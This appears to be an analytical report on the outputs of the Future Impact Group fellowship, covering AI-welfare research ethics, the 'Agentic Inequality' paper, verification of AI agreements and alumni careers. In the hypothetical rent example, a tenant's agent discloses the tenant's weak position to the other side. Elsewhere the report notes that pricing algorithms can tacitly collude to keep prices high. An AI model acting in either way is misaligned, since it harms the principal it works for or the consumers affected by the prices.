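A third FIG team is working with Jeff Sebo of New York University and collaborators at its Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy on three connected projects. The first is a research ethics framework for digital minds that draws on the rules for research on humans and animals. The team plans to publish it as a practical report for a general audience.

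Both experimental papers show why such a framework might help. Tagliabue and Dung exposed models to belittling letters, after pilot tests in which mild criticism had no effect and extreme language made the models refuse to continue. They considered dropping the criticism, but kept it because the knowledge might protect many future systems. They concede that this reasoning would not justify painful experiments on people who had not consented. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models free time but had no way to provide it, although researchers in the field advise against such promises. Rules for human research address both problems mainly by requiring consent, and it is unclear whether a language model can consent.

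The second project is about how to count digital minds, including connected minds and collective systems. This question already matters for the questionnaire results, because each total score combines answers from 42 separate conversations. Some philosophers argue that if language models are persons at all, every new conversation creates a new one. If so, the score doesn't describe the wellbeing of any one of those persons.

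The third project is about whether an AI system could have a body in some meaningful sense without having a biological one. The answer could change estimates of how likely AI systems are to be conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) compared 13 perspectives on consciousness, and language models got some of their lowest scores under the one that emphasises control of a body. The team does not seem to have published anything from the three projects yet.

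### Work without a FIG credit

FIG fellows may have contributed to the Digital Consciousness Model, but nobody has said so. Shiller advertised work on it to FIG applicants in spring 2025, and the finished report concludes that the evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively. Shiller and colleagues thank Mikaelson for feedback but do not mention FIG. Rethink Priorities labels *Beyond Mimicry* a "FIG Project" in its list of publications, but does not label the consciousness report that way.

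The published papers probably don't cover all of the work. The AI Cognition Initiative, the Rethink Priorities group behind both reports, writes that it supervised people through FIG on introspection, preferences and personality in AI systems. Only the work on preferences has led to a paper with a FIG label.

Patrick Butlin, Lucius Caviola and Elliott Thornley also recruited fellows in spring 2025, but none of them appears to have credited a FIG fellow in a published work. Some of their projects would not necessarily lead to a public credit. For example, on Future Impact Group's philosophy page, Butlin asked for detailed plans for experiments on AI preferences that small teams could afford to run, as material for a survey of open questions in AI welfare. Even good work on this project could result in only a paragraph in someone else's paper.

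In decision theory, Chi Nguyen and two colleagues wanted to collect good and deliberately flawed criticisms of philosophical arguments and train an AI system to tell them apart. They warned applicants that they might publish only part of their results, because such a system might also make AI more capable in general, and because a published test is less useful once later models may have trained on it.

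## AI policy research and what fellows did next

FIG's best-documented AI policy project was first listed on its philosophy page. In spring 2025, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind advertised "Agentic Inequality" there. They feared that people with more or stronger AI agents could exploit everyone else in ways that regulation might not catch. They described the project as "relatively under-specified" and best suited to people with research experience.

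A paper with the same title, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin, Gabriel and Hammond, 2026), appeared in October 2025 and was revised on 28 August 2026. According to its acknowledgements, the work "was supported by the Future Impact Group and the Cooperative AI Foundation". Gabriel and Hammond led the advertised project, so the paper almost certainly grew out of it. The acknowledgements do not establish who the fellows were. Matthew Sharp and Omer Bilgin are the obvious candidates, but neither they nor FIG seems to have confirmed it. It is also unclear whether FIG provided money, organisation or just the introduction.

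### Agents as delegates

An AI agent can take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out in software or on websites with little supervision. Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the gaps in power and outcomes that arise when people differ in whether they have agents, how good the agents are and how many they can run.

Availability depends partly on whether anyone offers an agent in a given country and whether the law allows it. Even then, some people can't afford the agent or don't know how to use it. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability and temperament. Temperament matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. The authors expect reasoning and access to outside tools to matter most, because an agent without tools can only give advice. Quantity helps because many agents can try different approaches at once, but the benefit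 shrinks when the agents are too alike. A varied team can outperform a larger, more uniform one.

Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from the older "digital divide" in computers and internet access. Someone with a better tool can take on only so much because they still have to do the work, whereas having a thousand agents is more like employing a large staff. Agents can also deal directly with each other, so the result of a bargain may depend on whose agent is better. Some studies have found that AI tools narrow gaps between workers by helping inexperienced ones most. Those studies looked at people working with a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect would last once agents run whole processes themselves.

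The contrast with laptops and broadband is convincing, but the contrast with lawyers and brokers is less so. Rich people have always paid others to act for them, and Sharp and colleagues accept that societies tolerate large gaps in access to such help. They leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. The low cost of copying an agent does seem new. A firm that doubles its legal team roughly doubles its legal bill, while a second copy of an agent adds only the cost of the computing power to run it. That could let a large company overwhelm its customers, but it could also give many of those customers something like a lawyer for the first time. Which effect is larger probably depends more on the price of agents than on the nature of delegation.

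In a hypothetical example, a landlord would accept any rent above £900 a month and a tenant would pay up to £1,100. Two equally good agents might settle on £1,000. But suppose the landlord has a premium agent that can search records of recent lettings, and enough copies of it to approach 50 other tenants at once. The tenant's free agent can't open the records, and is so agreeable that it mentions that the tenant's current lease ends on Friday. They settle on £1,080. The tenant pays £960 a year more than with an evenly matched agent, but still £20 a month less than their limit. Nobody has lied or broken a contract, so the tenant would have little basis for a lawsuit. Sharp and colleagues similarly argue that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up without a single clear wrong.

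### What could widen or narrow the gap

The most immediate cause of the gap is cost. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and running them gets more expensive as tasks get harder, so companies charge more for better reasoning and faster answers. Free access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only partly solves this, because users still need computing power and engineers to run it. Users who reach a model over the internet don't need these, but they depend on the provider, which can change the model or restrict access. Banks, cloud companies and software platforms also have power, because an agent can do little without connecting to their systems. Governments could widen the gap by allowing companies to export only weaker versions of their agents, much as some already restrict exports of advanced chips.

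Other trends could narrow the gap. The price of running models has been falling, and a cheap agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks. Agents that take instructions in ordinary language also require less technical skill. Sharp and colleagues point to the rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond that of earlier, more technical AI tools.

Their boldest proposal is "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires every citizen to have access to a decent agent. They borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society must fairly distribute the things people need whatever their aims in life. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones. Rich people could still have better agents, so in the illustration the tenant might get the rent down to £1,030 but not to £1,000.

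Sharp and colleagues also discuss the risks of these policies. A single public provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and limits on powerful agents could hold back useful work. Governments that act early know too little about the technology, but if they wait, it may be too entrenched to change. They do not choose between the policies, and their paper contains no new data. It ends with a research agenda that includes comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks and against each other. Such an experiment would probably suit a part-time fellow better than working out what distribution of agents is fair.

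### The round with Yoshua Bengio

The early 2026 round offered fellows a clearer form of credit: reports co-authored with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Fellows would also work with senior leaders at Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal. According to *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, the projects covered AI insurance and liability, the concentration of power through AI, and military AI and its safety risks. Applicants could come from fields such as insurance, economics or defence policy, and a strong background in AI was helpful but not essential.

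None of the promised reports with Bengio seems to have appeared yet. *Agentic Inequality*, FIG's best example, came out about seven months after its application deadline. Applications for the Bengio reports closed on 13 February 2026, so at that pace they would have been ready in September. They are a little late by that standard, but a policy report with a famous co-author may need more review than a conceptual paper. The promise of co-authorship also comes from the opportunities board's AI-generated summary, so the actual terms may have been looser. If the reports do appear, Bengio's name will attract readers but also make it harder to judge what the fellows contributed.

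### Other policy projects

Results from the projects on the AI Policy page are harder to find. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum planned a joint blog post on if-then commitments between states within the first month and a full paper by the end of week twelve. This was ambitious, since Leonard Dung expected his fellow only to have begun writing by then. No paper on the subject seems to credit FIG.

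Deric Cheng, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, wanted each fellow to publish a paper on one economic policy for a world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. On the policy page of Future Impact Group (FIG), he predicted that the collection would "immediately become the seminal work" in its field. In his EA Forum profile, Cheng writes that he has guided thirty fellows doing economic policy research at Convergence, but he does not mention FIG. Some of the thirty may have come through FIG and written papers that do not mention it.

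Hammond's second policy project was about algorithmic trading, one of the few settings where autonomous programs already adapt to each other with a lot at stake. Financial regulators try to prevent collusion and flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes, and he wanted to know which of their methods would work for AI agents. *Agentic Inequality* discusses a related problem, that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Hammond told applicants that he was not an expert on finance, law or economics, so the fellow would have had to supply that knowledge. This project does not seem to have led to a credited publication either.

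One large policy report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), lists FIG as one of Guillem Bas's two affiliations. It examines how states could check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. It focuses on chips because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Under one scheme, states would install special verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, inspected by all sides, where they could run checks without exposing each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues think that states cannot verify rules for data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI weapons because military secrecy makes verification harder.

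Bas is twelfth of 27 authors, listed roughly in order of contribution. Three FIG project leads, Rob Trager, Nick Caputo and Duan, are also authors. FIG had advertised work on verifying the use of computing power in September 2024, so Bas may have contributed as a fellow. But people can list an affiliation for other reasons, and nobody seems to have described his contribution as a fellowship project.

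### Work that outsiders cannot read

Some of FIG's policy work was not intended for publication. In September 2024, Luke Dawes wrote that participants had produced confidential memos to support meetings with American, European and Chinese cloud computing providers. Séb Krier's fellows were to write memos for Google DeepMind on topics such as how markets react to new models and how AI companies' safety policies compare. The memos for Longview Philanthropy's donors were also confidential.

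Work of this kind could matter more than a published paper. A good memo that reaches someone just before a meeting may change what they ask for, while many policy papers have few readers in government. But an outsider can't check a memo's facts or compare it with what the reader already knew, and even the reader may not know whether it changed a decision. Praise from a client would be weak evidence for the same reason, though it would mean more if the client kept paying for memos or hired the writer. Under Longview's listing, the work could continue indefinitely, and people who fitted well might get full-time roles. Neither FIG nor Longview seems to have reported whether any fellow got such a role.

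Support work is also hard to trace. Trager wanted fellows to prepare background research for two meetings on advanced AI and international security, summarise the discussions and help with logistics. A fellow could do all of this well and leave no public sign of it. FIG's published output therefore probably understates how much work its fellows have done, and it can't be used to judge the quality of their unpublished work.

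### Where fellows went

FIG also aims to change its fellows' careers, and Dawes made his most specific claims about this in the September 2024 announcement. He wrote that participants had co-authored papers "under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML", two of the leading machine learning conferences, and that alumni had received offers from OpenAI, GovAI and "the UK's AI Policy Team". He gave no names, titles or numbers.

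These claims are weaker than they first appear. A paper is under consideration as soon as someone submits it, and the conferences reject most submissions. When Dawes posted on 18 September, NeurIPS had not yet announced its decisions, but no paper could have been under consideration at ICML, which had held its 2024 conference in July and would not take papers for the next one until the new year. He may have reused text from earlier in the year. The job offers are more impressive, especially for a programme only a year old, but Dawes did not say how many people had taken part or how many accepted their offers. GovAI researchers also supervised FIG projects, so GovAI's offers may have gone to people its staff already knew. That would still be a success for FIG, which promises useful contacts.

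Thomas Van Damme has the clearest public record of any alumnus. In October 2025, he joined the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, through the Talos Fellowship to work on scenarios for the future of AI. The Talos Fellowship trains people for European AI policy careers and pays for placements of four to six months. The centre's announcement, *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, mentions research experience from his "FIG Fellowship". He has since become a foresight analyst at the centre, according to his staff profile.

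The profile describes an earlier post as a research associate at the Safe AI Forum, where he studied how existing regimes inspect source code and what people trying to verify AI agreements could learn from them. It does not mention FIG, but this was probably his fellowship, because FIG calls its fellows research associates and Siddiqui and Duan led their FIG project from the Safe AI Forum. If so, it is the closest thing to a visible result from that project.

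Van Damme's move fits Mehta and Dawes's hopes for FIG very well, but it is hard to tell how much FIG contributed. At the University of Antwerp, he had already built an index of resilience to misinformation for an EU institution, and he had led two winning hackathon teams. Before that he had been a maritime archaeologist, so he could evidently change fields without FIG. The Talos Fellowship then gave him training and a funded placement at his future employer. FIG may have strengthened his application to Talos, or Talos may have accepted him anyway.

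Sharp's case is less clear. He lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as his affiliation in the August 2026 paper. That would be a good outcome for a former fellow, but nobody has confirmed that he was one, and he may have been at the initiative before the project began.

Even a longer list of successful alumni would not show how much FIG helped them, because FIG and its project leads choose people who seem likely to do well, and many leads asked for applicants who already had research experience. Some of those people would have found similar work without FIG. To estimate its effect, FIG could ask the applicants it accepted and those it narrowly rejected about their work two years later. As a hypothetical example, if 12 of 30 fellows and 10 of 30 narrowly rejected applicants were working on AI policy or safety, FIG could claim credit for about two careers rather than 12. With groups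 this small, a difference of two could easily be chance, so FIG would need to combine several rounds.

FIG seems to have published no such comparison and no survey of its alumni. Dawes wrote in 2024 that past participants credited FIG with research experience, a clearer sense of direction and lasting contacts. But FIG chose which comments to pass on, and fellows can judge what they learned more easily than what they would have done otherwise. If a part-time fellowship changes nothing, fellows lose only some unpaid evenings and weekends, though their project lead also loses the hours of supervision.
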